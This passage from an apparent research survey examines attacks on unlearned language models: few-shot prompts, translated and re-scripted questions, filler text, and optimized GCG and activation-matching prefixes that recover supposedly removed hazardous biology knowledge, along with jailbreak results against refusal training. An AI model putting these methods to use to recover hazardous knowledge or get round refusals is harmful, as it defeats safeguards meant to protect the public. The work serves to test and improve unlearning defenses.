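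The low scores of the other four methods (RMU, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad) are not good evidence of forgetting, because the examples also made these models fail the safe biology questions. After target or boundary examples, every model unlearned with these methods scored 25% or 26% on the safe questions, while the base models still scored at least 99%. Many of the scores on the hazardous questions are also consistent with a model choosing the same letter almost every time.

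Zephyr ELM again did the opposite. Its score on the safe questions rose from 28% to 77% with target examples and to 93% with boundary examples, so most of the harmless knowledge that ELM seemed to have destroyed was still there.

### Why examples can lower accuracy

Diamant and colleagues did not test why examples made some models worse. Plausibly, several biology questions may activate RMU's topic detector more than a single question does, and so trigger stronger suppression. The model's later layers draw on every earlier part of the prompt, so noise from the examples can reach the final question.

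Some of the results fit this explanation. General-biology examples lowered the score of Zephyr RMU by 3 points, while target and boundary examples, which are closer to the hazardous material, lowered it by about 7. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that the penalty on forget text spreads to the same content when it appears in a prompt. Doshi and Stickland's jurisprudence examples, which were unrelated to the unlearned topic, raised the score of a Llama RMU model. The comparison is rough, though, because Doshi and Stickland used different models and chose their best prompt.

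Other results fit less well. On Zephyr, SimNPO lost about 19 points after each of the three kinds of example, with no sign that hazardous ones did more harm. A damaged model might also be confused by seeing examples answered in words before a question answered with a letter. This mismatch cannot be the whole cause, since the base models lost at most about 2 points. Testing with solved questions on an unrelated subject, in the same format and of the same length, would help separate the effect of the topic from that of the prompt's form.

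### Other few-shot tests

Jang and colleagues used five other WMDP-Bio questions as examples and found the attack ineffective against both RMU and ELM. For ELM, this may be because they used the kind of example that helped least in WMDP++. A tester who tried only those examples could easily conclude that ELM resists few-shot prompts.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, tested newer models with five hazardous-biology examples in the prompt. Their method finds the main directions in the forget-set gradients, which harmless text largely shares, and reduces them before changing the weights. Given the examples, the base Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.7%. After unlearning, it scored 51.1% with NPO, 39.4% with gradient difference, 29.4% with RMU, 14.8% with SimNPO and 0.1% with RepSelect. These accuracies are for sampled answers and are not comparable with the 25% guessing rate. The base Qwen3.5-9B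 scored only 16.3% on the same measure.

NPO may have scored high because it had unlearned little, rather than because the examples recovered anything. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and in their main experiment on Llama, NPO had barely reduced the probability of hazardous answers by then. They also tuned every method to minimize its score after five examples. RepSelect's result is therefore evidence that a developer can defend against a known few-shot attack, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar prompts. The methods ranked the same with ten examples.

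Che and colleagues tried translated questions and many-shot prompts, which contain far more examples than the usual handful. They found both "consistently unsuccessful" and left them out of their comparison, so their worst-case scores do not cover either attack. All their models derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The WMDP++ results for Llama broadly agree, with a largest gain of 6 points, for ELM. On Zephyr, however, ELM gained 29 points from the same kind of examples, so a few-shot attack that fails on one base model may still work on another with the same unlearning method.

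## Translation and multilingual queries

Che and colleagues had no success with translated questions, but other researchers have found unlearned models that answer a question incorrectly in English but correctly in French. Part of the disagreement arises because papers often discuss three different tests together.

| Test | What the tester changes | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Translated question | The language of the question, and usually of the answer | The base model on the same translated questions |
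| Cross-language transfer | The languages in which the model learns the facts, unlearns them and answers questions about them | The model before unlearning and a model that never learned the facts, both tested in every query language |
| Foreign-language filler | The text in front of a question that stays in English | The base model with the same filler, and the unlearned model with English filler of the same length |

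The controls matter because most models are weaker outside English. Suppose a base model scores 65% on four-option questions in English but only 35% in Hindi, and the unlearned model scores 30% in English and 34% in Hindi. Measured against the English scores, translation recovers (34 − 30) ÷ (65 − 30), or 11%, of what unlearning removed. But guessing would score 25%, so in Hindi the base model is only 10 points above chance and the unlearned model is still 9 points above it. A tester needs the Hindi base score to see that unlearning had almost no effect in Hindi.

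### Why forgetting may not carry across languages

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues looked inside the model for the reason. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), they translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on its invented authors in one or more languages. They then made each model forget two authors in one language and asked about them in all five. German shares its script and language family with English, Turkish shares only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. The main unlearning method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer. An entailment model scored the responses.

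Even before unlearning, a Qwen model that had learned about the authors only in English scored 93% on English questions and 11% on German ones. When the researchers asked in German but told the model to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model could interpret the German questions and retrieve the facts, but it usually failed to state them in German.

This fits a common picture of multilingual models, in which the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share and the later layers turn it into words of one language. Xiang and colleagues compared the Qwen model's activations before and after DPO to see where unlearning acts. The activations changed little in the early and middle layers, where an English question and its translation also stayed about as similar to each other as before, but diverged in the later layers. Unlearning therefore seems to leave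 the shared representation largely intact and to suppress the step that puts the fact into words. A model asked in another language could retrieve the same fact and express it in words that unlearning has not suppressed.

The comparison is limited because activations are fairly similar even for unrelated questions, and similar activations do not prove that the model retrieves the same fact. In a separate analysis, the activations for Chinese questions before and after unlearning had diverged by layer 10. The explanation may not apply to RMU, because RMU disrupts activations in the early layers.

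Xiang and colleagues then undid much of the suppression by changing the activations directly. They made a second copy of the model forget some other authors and recorded how this shifted its activations on English questions. Subtracting the average shift from the first unlearned model's activations restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The method worked in all five languages, while random shifts of the same size restored much less.

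This last step is tampering rather than prompting, since it requires access to the model's activations. It also requires a copy of the model from before unlearning, and anyone with that copy could ask it the questions directly. The researchers tuned the strength of the change on the forgotten facts, so the percentages are upper bounds. The experiment is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, but it doesn't show that a translated question can retrieve it.

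### How far forgetting spreads

Translating a question recovers much more of the unlearned information when the model originally learned the facts in several languages. The table shows Qwen's scores before and after DPO unlearning in English.

| Language of question | Learned in English only | Learned in all five languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% → 3% | 95% → 7% |
| Chinese | 14% → 10% | 100% → 92% |
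| German | 11% → 4% | 95% → 50% |
| Russian | 15% → 6% | 97% → 78% |
| Turkish | 10% → 6% | 92% → 43% |

Translation helps very little against the model that learned the facts only in English, but asking the other model in Chinese recovers nearly everything. Unlearning in all five languages lowered every score to about 1% or less.

Unlearning in a language in which the model recalls few of the facts can also cause forgetting in another language. After learning facts about the authors in Turkish, Qwen scored 99% in Turkish and 11% in English, yet unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score to 44%.

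Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma with gradient ascent and NPO. Each row below covers a model that learned the facts in one language, unlearned them in English and then answered questions in the original language.

| Language of learning and question | Before | After DPO | After gradient ascent | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 91% | 49% | 12% | 37% |
| German | 95% | 16% | 10% | 41% |
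| Russian | 90% | 30% | 18% | 34% |
| Turkish | 91% | 8% | 12% | 31% |

Gradient ascent spread forgetting furthest in three of the four languages, but this may reflect general damage more than targeted forgetting. Gradient ascent in English lowered the Chinese score by 79 points, while gradient ascent in Chinese lowered it by only 40. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not match the methods for strength. They report the effect on retained authors only for DPO on Qwen.

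In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues trained Aya-Expanse-8B on TOFU in ten languages, then unlearned two authors from the dataset in one language at a time. They used NPO and two forms of gradient difference, one of which also penalizes departures from the original model's predictions. With all three methods, the model forgot mostly in the language used for unlearning. The pattern of forgetting across language pairs was also similar, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 between methods, though forgetting spread least with NPO.

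In one example, the model had unlearned an author in English with gradient difference. When asked in English which award he had won, it made one up, but when asked in French, it correctly named the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in French instead, the model got the question wrong in both languages, but its French answer only repeated part of the author's name.

Researchers disagree about what determines how well unlearning in one language transfers to others. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Every Language Counts*, found that misinformation learned in one language spreads to others and that unlearning in English alone does not remove it. They attributed the differences between languages mainly to the amount of training text in each. Farashah and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the differences. With one method, unlearning in Russian lowered the probability of correct answers in English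 to 20% of its earlier value, while unlearning in English lowered it in Russian only to 38%. Similarity in grammar predicted transfer better than similarity in sounds, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, which accounts for at most 16% of the variation.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that script, language family and the amount of training text all matter. Their results support the role of training text for English but not for Chinese, which also has a lot of it. When Qwen had learned the facts in Turkish, DPO unlearning removed 55 points in English, 29 in German, 17 in Chinese and 16 in Russian. The effect was largest for English and German, which share Turkish's script.

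How well unlearning carries over to other languages also depends on what the model unlearns. Farashah and colleagues used English questions to train a model to choose "Unknown" instead of a national stereotype, and the model then gave fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages tested. Training a model to choose one option may carry over more easily than training it to forget a particular fact.

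Unlearning can also remove more than intended. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts about recent events in ten languages and tried six unlearning methods. Facts that were meant to be forgotten in every language remained accessible in some, and trying to remove a fact from only one language also caused losses in others. Some models did nearly as well as before on a general multilingual test but had lost much of their knowledge of closely related events, such as another hurricane from the same season.

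### The 174-language benchmark

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test so far, covering 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of them with little training text. The researchers used three small models: Tiny Aya (built for many languages), Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained 27 copies of each model on TOFU, each in a different language, and then made every copy forget 20 authors in that same language. Doing this separately with SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU produced 243 unlearned models. For each language and model, they also trained a control without those 20 authors.

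To compare methods fairly, Skow and colleagues stopped unlearning at the first checkpoint that had removed at least 95% of the knowledge in the training language. They measured knowledge by the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for length:

removal = 1 − (p_unlearned − p_control) ÷ (p_before − p_control)

A removal of 100% means the correct answer is no more probable than in the control, and a higher figure means it is less probable.

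| Method | Removal in training language | Removal, question translated | Removal, question and answer translated | Other languages with at least 90% removal | Access left in worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| Gradient difference | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

RMU removed all measurable knowledge in the training language but left the most knowledge accessible in other languages. Gradient difference left the least, but it pushed the correct answers below their level in a model that had never learned them. Some of its apparent success may therefore come from damage to the model's use of other languages.

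RMU did much better when only the question was in another language, likely because of how the researchers measured probability. They gave the model the correct answer one token at a time and recorded how probable each next token was. The words of an answer in the training language can therefore trigger RMU's topic detector, but when the answer is also in another language, none of the text looks like the forget set.

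These percentages are shares of very different amounts, however. Before unlearning, fine-tuning had raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.47 when only the question was in another language and by 0.09 when both the question and the answer were. As a rough comparison, RMU left 9% of the first increase, or about 0.04, and 36% of the second, or about 0.03. An attacker might therefore do just as well by asking in another language and requesting the answer in the original one.

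The worst language often differed between models. Skow and colleagues ranked only languages in which the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.10 before unlearning and exceeded the control by at least 0.05. They tested 70 models unlearned with each method. Russian was the worst language for 27 of the RMU models, English for 10 and Arabic for 6. For SimNPO, Kannada was worst for only 5 models, and North Levantine Arabic and Kamba for 4 each. For gradient difference, Russian, Simplified Chinese and North Levantine Arabic were each worst for 4 models, and in 12 models no language remained above the control. A tester who tries only one or two languages could easily miss the worst one.

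Changing the script of a question can be enough to get around unlearning, even within one language. Skow and colleagues wrote Hindi questions both in Devanagari, the usual script, and in Latin letters, and kept the answers in Devanagari. In one example, unlearning a fact with the Latin-letter questions lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in Devanagari.

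The effect was consistent over 318 facts. Unlearning raised the negative log-probability of the answer by 6.05 more with SimNPO, and 8.26 more with RMU, when the test used the same script as unlearning than when it used the other script. These differences correspond to factors of about 420 and 3,900 in probability. The language and meaning of the questions were the same in both scripts, so the methods had suppressed the response to particular written forms of the question.

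Unlearning in more languages can reduce this leakage, but it also produces more gibberish. In a separate experiment, Skow and colleagues used SimNPO on models that had learned the facts in six languages. After unlearning in English alone, the models fully revealed 55% of the facts across the six languages, according to a judge model. Unlearning in the best set of three languages lowered this to 20%, and unlearning in all six lowered it to 14%. Gibberish responses rose from 3% with English alone to 13% with three languages and 17% with six.

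How far forgetting spreads to other languages also depends on which languages are used for unlearning. The researchers' selection method, COVER, predicts this spread by comparing the model's activations on harmless translated text. On new sets of TOFU authors, unlearning in the three languages it chose left 8% to 27% less access to the unlearned information in the remaining languages than unlearning in an average set of three.

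### Models that answer in another language

Unlearning in English can also change the language the model replies in. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), Hwang, Kim and colleagues invented 40 people and taught models seven facts about each in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean. They then applied gradient ascent and gradient difference in English only.

Afterwards, Qwen2-7B scored zero on the forgotten people in every language except Chinese when the researchers compared its answers with the reference text. It also scored close to zero on the people it was supposed to remember. The model had begun to answer almost every question in Chinese, whatever language the question was in. When the researchers used ChatGPT to judge the meaning of the answers instead, the gradient-difference model still gave 43% of the forgotten facts and 90% of the retained ones in response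 to English questions.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent makes the English words of the answer improbable, and that a multilingual model can meet this training objective by switching to equivalent words in another language. Llama-3.1-8B also began to answer English questions in Spanish. Llama 2, trained mostly on English text, continued to answer in the language of the question. The switching almost disappeared when the researchers applied unlearning in all five languages.

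The 43% score overstates how much the model remembered. Some facts have few possible values, such as two genders, three religions and three levels of education, so random guessing from the lists of values would get about 20% right. The reported scores are also all multiples of 1/14, which suggests that the forget set contained only two people. A difference of one or two answers between languages therefore means little.

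### Hindi filler before an English question

When Jang and colleagues put irrelevant Hindi text before the original English questions, only the ELM model's WMDP-Bio score rose by much. It reached 57.3%, which reversed roughly three-quarters of the drop that ELM had caused.

The Hindi filler contained no answers, and the model did not need to understand a biology question in Hindi. The filler may work because a long Hindi passage is very different from the English text on which ELM trained the novice role. Irrelevant English text was less effective, so length alone does not explain the gain. Testing the base model with the same filler would show whether any of the gain came from a general improvement in test performance.

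The failed attack on RMU is consistent with the results of Jang and colleagues, who used probes and detected no sign of the answers in the activations. But a probe can detect only what a particular prompt brings into the activations, and Łucki and colleagues used an optimized string to show that an RMU model can still hold the knowledge in its weights.

### Why translation often recovers little

A failed translation attack may mean only that the model is weak in the query language. On a four-option reading test, where the passage contains the answer and guessing scores 25%, Skow and colleagues measured Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at 84% in English, 42% in Hindi and 25% in Somali. A model that cannot answer from a passage it has been given is unlikely to reveal a forgotten fact in that language. Lynch and colleagues' Harry Potter test in Spanish and Russian had the same problem.

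The model may also have learned the facts only in English, in which case translation has little to recover even before unlearning. This probably explains much of the low leakage in Gupta and colleagues' multilingual test on TOFU, where only 3% of responses counted as leaks. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the models in the 174-language benchmark. In that benchmark, learning about the authors in one language raised the probability of the correct answer in the others by only 0.03 on average, and just 30% of those languages passed Skow and colleagues' threshold for usable knowledge.

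Their scoring rule, ROUGE-L, could also have missed some leaks. When Xiang and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgments in English, Chinese and German, ROUGE-L matched the human judgment on 62% to 68% of answers, while a GPT-5 judge matched it on 94% to 96%. A translation test therefore needs a judge that recognizes the fact in any language, including one the tester did not ask for.

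Every study that found large leaks across languages used facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, usually in several languages at once. Models learn WMDP's subject matter during pretraining, and no study has shown a comparable leak of that material from translation alone. A fair test on WMDP would start with a base model that does well on the translated questions and include languages with different scripts.

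## Optimized suffixes and prefixes, and models trained to resist attack

Rewording, worked examples and translation all depend on someone guessing which prompt might work. An automated search instead starts from an arbitrary string, changes one piece at a time, and keeps the changes that measurably bring the model closer to a chosen output. The resulting string is usually meaningless to people, but an attacker can still paste it into a prompt.

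### How greedy coordinate gradient search works

The best-known method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search, published in 2023 as a way to make chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The attacker chooses a question x and a target y, which is the text the model should produce. For a string s placed after the question, GCG tries to minimize

loss(s) = −(1/L) × Σ log p(y_t | x, s, y_1 … y_(t−1))

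where y_t is the t-th token of the target and L is the number of target tokens. The loss is low when the model finds the target probable. To find a universal string, the attacker averages the loss over several questions. Each step of the search then works as follows:

1. The algorithm runs the model on the current string and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token took that position.
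2. At each position, it shortlists the tokens with the largest estimated decrease.
3. It picks a batch of single-token swaps at random from the shortlists and runs the model on each one.
4. It keeps the swap with the lowest actual loss and starts again from the new string.

The third step is needed because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, while a swap replaces a whole token. Suppose the search can use only the words "lamp", "river" and "seven", and the string has three positions, all filled with "lamp". The target is 1862, the year of the lighthouse on the invented island of Orrin Skerry. The model gives 1862 a probability of 2%, so the loss is −ln 0.02 = 3.91. The table shows the best swap at each position according to the gradient.

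| Position | Swap | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lamp → river | 3.71 | 3.80 |
| 2 | lamp → river | 3.01 | 4.05 |
| 3 | lamp → seven | 3.21 | 3.10 |

The swap at position 2 has the best estimate, but it actually increases the loss. GCG chooses the swap at position 3, which raises the probability of the target to 4.5%, and the next step starts from "lamp lamp seven". With a realistic vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 20-token string, there are about 640,000 possible single swaps. Running the model on all of them at every step would be far too slow, so the search depends on the gradient for a useful shortlist.

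AutoPrompt, an older method, uses the same gradient as GCG but chooses one position first and compares swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. Beam search builds the string from left to right, adding likely next tokens and keeping several of the best partial strings.

Attackers typically optimize a prompt to elicit an agreeable opening, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. This target suits refusal-trained models better than unlearned ones, since an RMU model could produce the same opening and follow it with gibberish. Optimizing for the correct answer instead may force out that answer even when the model lacks the knowledge, unless the string is universal (one string that works across many questions).

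### Why the search first failed against RMU

In 2024, RMU's developers ran the GCG search against a large model unlearned with a predecessor of RMU. The search failed, although it had quickly broken the base model.

Dang and colleagues explained this with a theoretical argument about the gradient. Let e_i represent the choice of token at position i, h the activation at the layer where RMU acts, g the later layers and J the attacker's loss. By the chain rule,

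∇J with respect to e_i = (∂h/∂e_i)ᵀ × ∇J(g(h)) with respect to h

If RMU worked perfectly, h would equal the fixed vector c·u on any hazardous text, whichever token the attacker chose. The factor ∂h/∂e_i would then be zero, and so would the whole gradient. In practice, h differs slightly from c·u, so the gradient is tiny and unreliable. In the lighthouse example, every estimated loss would be close to 3.91, and the shortlists would be little better than random.

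Security researchers call this gradient masking. The defense hides which direction an attack should move in, but strings that break the model may still exist. Dang and colleagues treated the lack of a signal as a form of robustness. They cited the failed GCG experiment as support but didn't run a search of their own. Their analysis also assumes that every token of the prompt already has the noisy activation. A string that stopped the model from recognizing the topic would violate that assumption.

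A suffix is poorly suited to this because, in these models, the activation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix therefore can't change how the model processes the question. By the time the model reaches the suffix, RMU has already replaced the question's activations with noise, and the later tokens draw on that noise. A prefix comes before the question, so it can affect how the model processes it.

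Łucki and colleagues found that RMU responds sharply to particular keywords, and that once a keyword triggers noise, the noise continues through the rest of the prompt. They first tried to avoid triggering it by inserting stray characters into the questions at regular intervals. They tested 13 kinds of insertion at six spacings, but the model's score on WMDP-Bio hardly changed. They then used the model's activations to find the tokens that triggered the noise and broke up only those, which greatly improved the score. On one sample question, the model had written gibberish before the edits, but afterward it gave the right letter and continued in coherent text.

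The edits left the question's wording intact and added nothing about the answer. They differed from question to question, so they are not a universal attack, but they show that the RMU model could still answer some questions when its detector missed the keywords. They also show that untargeted changes are a poor test of this ability.

### Matching the original model's activations

For their universal attack, Łucki and colleagues searched for a prefix and changed the objective. The target became the opening of the base model's own response, and they added a second term:

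distance(s) = average of ‖h_unlearned(s, x) − h_base(s, x)‖²

The distance is averaged over tokens and a chosen set of layers. Both models receive the same prefix and question, and the distance is small when the unlearned model processes them as the base model does. For RMU, the researchers compared activations at the three layers the method had changed. They included both question and response tokens, and gave early response tokens more weight because noise that starts early affects everything after it.

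The distance probably helps because it rewards partial progress. With the ordinary loss, a prefix that delays the noise by a few words scores no better than one that does nothing, unless the improvement persists through the later layers and makes the target more probable. The distance measures the improvement where the noise begins. Łucki and colleagues also used long prefixes, started each harder search from a prefix that had worked on an easier prompt, and attacked a smaller model than RMU's developers had, so their success does not show how much the distance contributed.

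They developed the attack on six questions that the base model answered correctly and the unlearned model did not, then scored it on all of WMDP-Bio. The six questions can account for at most 0.5 percentage points of any gain. The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B in plain text and in chat format, which adds the markers that a chat service puts around a user's message. The base model scored 64.4% in plain text and 63.5% in chat format. The researchers trained the refusing model with DPO.

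| Model | Plain query | With prefix | Recovery fraction | Plain query, chat format | With prefix, chat format | Recovery fraction, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 70% | 31.7% | 51.4% | 62% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 47% | 32.5% | 49.4% | 55% |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 58% | 30.0% | 47.8% | 53% |

RMU, which had seemed immune to the ordinary search, lost the most in both formats. The other two models ranked differently in each format, so there is no clear evidence that NPO resists prefixes better than refusal training does.

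Many prefixes worked only with the chat markers or only without them. One prefix produced a score of 51.4% with the markers and 31.2% without them. A tester who tries a prefix in only one format could miss most of its effect, and a prefix that works on a downloaded model may fail on a service that formats messages differently.

The gains were smaller on the cybersecurity questions, where the base model scored 42.6%. The prefix raised RMU's score from 27.7% to 35.3%, NPO's from 32.7% to 37.0% and the refusal-trained model's from 33.5% to 36.7%. The first two gains are well outside sampling error, but the third is only about two standard errors in size.

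Łucki and colleagues found that the prefixes with the best multiple-choice scores did not necessarily restore the RMU model's ability to converse. Some prefixes did make it converse fluently about the WMDP questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The 53.9% score is strong evidence that the knowledge is still in the weights, but it probably overstates how much practical help a user could get from the model.

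A search can therefore fail because of a poor objective, a badly placed string or a bad starting point, even when the model still has the knowledge. RMU's developers checked that their search worked on the base model, but that model adds no noise to its activations, so the check could not detect gradient masking. A better control would be a model whose knowledge is known to be present but hidden by the same kind of noise.

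### Whether the attack needs the original model

The attacker needs the base model to calculate the distance, but anyone who has the base model can simply ask it the hazardous questions. Łucki and colleagues reply that an attacker without it could make a substitute by fine-tuning the unlearned model. Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples restored most of their RMU model's score but brought the NPO model only to 52.7%, so the NPO model would make a poorer substitute with that few examples. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples fully restored every model. Their published scores come from searches that used the real base model, so it is unclear how well a substitute would work.

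The substitute doesn't fully resolve the objection, because someone who has restored the knowledge by fine-tuning doesn't need a prefix either. The finished prefix would mainly help people using a hosted service that runs the same unlearned model.

The objection matters much less when the attack is used as a test. The base model only guides the search for a prefix. When the tester scores the prefix, the unlearned model answers alone, given only the prefix and the question. A developer checking an unlearning method also already has the base model.

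The remaining concern is whether the search could have copied answers from the base model into the prefix. A 100-token prefix could in principle encode the answers to 750 four-option questions, since each token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15 bits, for a total of about 1,500 bits. But the search used only six questions, so it had no access to the other 1,267 answers.

The prefix could also have made the model better at taking tests in general. Łucki and colleagues do not report a score for the base model with a prefix. Che and colleagues found that their best prompt attack raised their base model's score by 5 points. If the base model's score here also rose by 5 points, the prefix would still have recovered 61% of the score lost to RMU, down from 70%.

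### The same attack on five unlearning methods

Diamant and colleagues included this attack in their WMDP++ benchmark and ran it against five unlearning methods on two base models. They again searched for prefixes using a few questions that the base model answered correctly and the unlearned model got wrong, then scored the unlearned model on the full test with the prefix added. The table shows the biology results and each model's MMLU score without the prefix.

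| Model | Plain query | With prefix | Recovery fraction | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 69.1% | – | – | 60.1% |
| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 7% | 40.2% |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 44% | 53.9% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 62% | 49.0% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 79% | 37.1% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 84% | 53.8% |
| Zephyr, base | 65.9% | – | – | 58.7% |
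| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 14% | 57.6% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 49.3% | 58% | 52.8% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 65% | 42.3% |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 47% | 52.7% |

The fraction for SimNPO on Zephyr is zero because the prefix did worse than the plain query.

On Llama, the prefixes recovered most of what NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad had seemed to remove. Few-shot examples and scripted dialogues had left all three models close to the guessing rate, but with the right prefix the OrthoGrad model came within 7 points of the base model. Diamant and colleagues had chosen the training settings for these models by looking for a large drop under the plain query and a small loss on MMLU, criteria that don't favor removing knowledge over suppressing it.

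RMU looks by far the most resistant method on Llama, but the RMU-trained model also lost much of its general ability. Its MMLU score fell by 20 points, and it correctly answered only 26% of the safe, expert-level biology questions, about what guessing would give. It may have failed on the hazardous questions because it could no longer handle biology at all.

However, general damage does not by itself make a model resistant. The SimNPO version of Llama had an even lower MMLU score and answered only 29% of the safe questions, but the prefix still raised its hazardous score to 60.1%. Some of SimNPO's damage to harmless knowledge may therefore be suppression as well. Running MMLU and the safe questions with the prefix would test this and also show whether the prefix affected RMU's general damage.

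On the cybersecurity questions, where the base Llama model scored 44.4%, the prefix raised OrthoGrad's score from 27.6% to 40.0%, SimNPO's from 27.6% to 38.7% and NPO's from 36.2% to 41.7%. ELM gained less than 3 points. RMU stayed at the guessing rate, but its MMLU score had fallen to 23.0%, so the model was guessing on nearly every subject and its result is not evidence that it can resist the attack.

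### Two scores for one RMU model

Łucki et al. and Diamant et al. attacked the same public RMU version of Zephyr-7B, so differences in unlearning can't explain why their results disagree. One group's prefix raised the model's WMDP-Bio score to 53.9%, a recovery of 70%, while the other's raised it to only 36.4%, a recovery of 14%. The 17.5-point gap between the scores is about nine standard errors.

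Diamant and colleagues used the code published by Łucki and colleagues, but their attack differed, most clearly in keeping a term in the objective that favors fluent text, which Łucki and colleagues had dropped. Effective strings often look nothing like ordinary language, so this term could have steered the search away from the best ones. The groups also introduced the questions with slightly different wording, and a prefix can be very sensitive to format. Some of the gap may come from the choice of training questions or from a lucky or unlucky start.

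The NPO results suggest that the second attack was not weak in general. It brought a Zephyr NPO model to 51.7%, while the first group's attack brought a different NPO model to 46.0%. Its shortcomings seem to have mattered more for RMU. It may have lacked the extra weight on early tokens and the comparison within the question, which Łucki and colleagues had added specifically for RMU. WMDP++ does not mention either adjustment in describing the attack, though the code may have included them.

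The higher score better indicates what the model still knows. The disagreement also casts doubt on the 28.1% result for RMU on Llama. The attack missed most of the recoverable knowledge in one RMU model and may have done the same on Llama, so RMU's large lead over the other methods in WMDP++ could partly be due to a weak attack.

### Latent adversarial training under prompt attacks

Developers can respond to such attacks by simulating an attacker during training. In the published tests, this helped somewhat against prompts not used in training, but most of the attacks on unlearned models in those tests were weak.

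Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on the Harry Potter task by adding it to a stronger version of Eldan and Russinovich's method that also trains the model away from the original books. The table shows how familiar the models appeared to be with the series when the researchers translated the prompts into Spanish, added jailbreak wording, or supplied a summary or short passages from the books.

| Model | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Book passages | MMLU |
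|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, base | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 | 46.7% |
| Original method | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 46.3% |
| Stronger version | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 | 45.6% |
| Stronger version with LAT | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 | 43.9% |

LAT clearly lowered familiarity in three of the four tests, and lowered it most with summaries. In the fourth, which used book passages, the difference of 0.004 is much smaller than the standard error of 0.016 for the model without LAT. None of the test prompts appeared in LAT's training, so training against small changes in activations also helped against changes in text.

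These prompts were not a hard test, however. Even without LAT, the unlearned models revealed at most about a fifth as much as the base model, so LAT had little leakage left to prevent. All the prompts were fixed in advance, and the researchers did not search for strings tailored to the LAT model. To and Le's automated search drew out many more references to the series from models unlearned with the original method, although some of those references were forced. Running the same search against a LAT model would be more informative.

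Sheshadri and colleagues tested RMU with LAT on WMDP only under the plain query and after brief fine-tuning, so their results provide no evidence about prompt attacks on hazardous knowledge. Jang and colleagues reworded the questions for a model trained with RMU and LAT and recovered little, but the model had also lost general ability.

Sheshadri and colleagues did use GCG, but on models trained to refuse harmful requests rather than on unlearned ones. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against three versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The version with LAT was also trained against changes to the vectors that represent the input tokens, so LAT alone may not explain the improvement.

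| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot prompt with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The training included no optimized strings and no jailbreak prompts like those PAIR generates, yet it made both kinds of attack less successful. The true success rates may be even lower, since the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successes counted by their automatic judge were false positives.

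In a comparison on Llama-2-7b-chat, training against an attack helped most with that attack. One version of the model was trained directly against GCG suffixes, and another only against changes to the input vectors. GCG succeeded 0.7% of the time against the first and 1.9% against the second. PAIR, which neither version was trained against, succeeded 6.5% of the time against the first and 3.0% against the second, compared with 17.7% against the original model.

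These results are encouraging for adversarial training but provide little evidence about unlearning. A model can learn to refuse under many kinds of attack and still have all the knowledge in its weights. GCG's ordinary target is also better suited to overcoming refusals, so even if its success rate is low, a search that matches the base model's activations might still recover the knowledge. The evidence for TAR has a different weakness, since the TAR model that Che and colleagues attacked with prompts could barely hold a conversation.

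### Training against a probe

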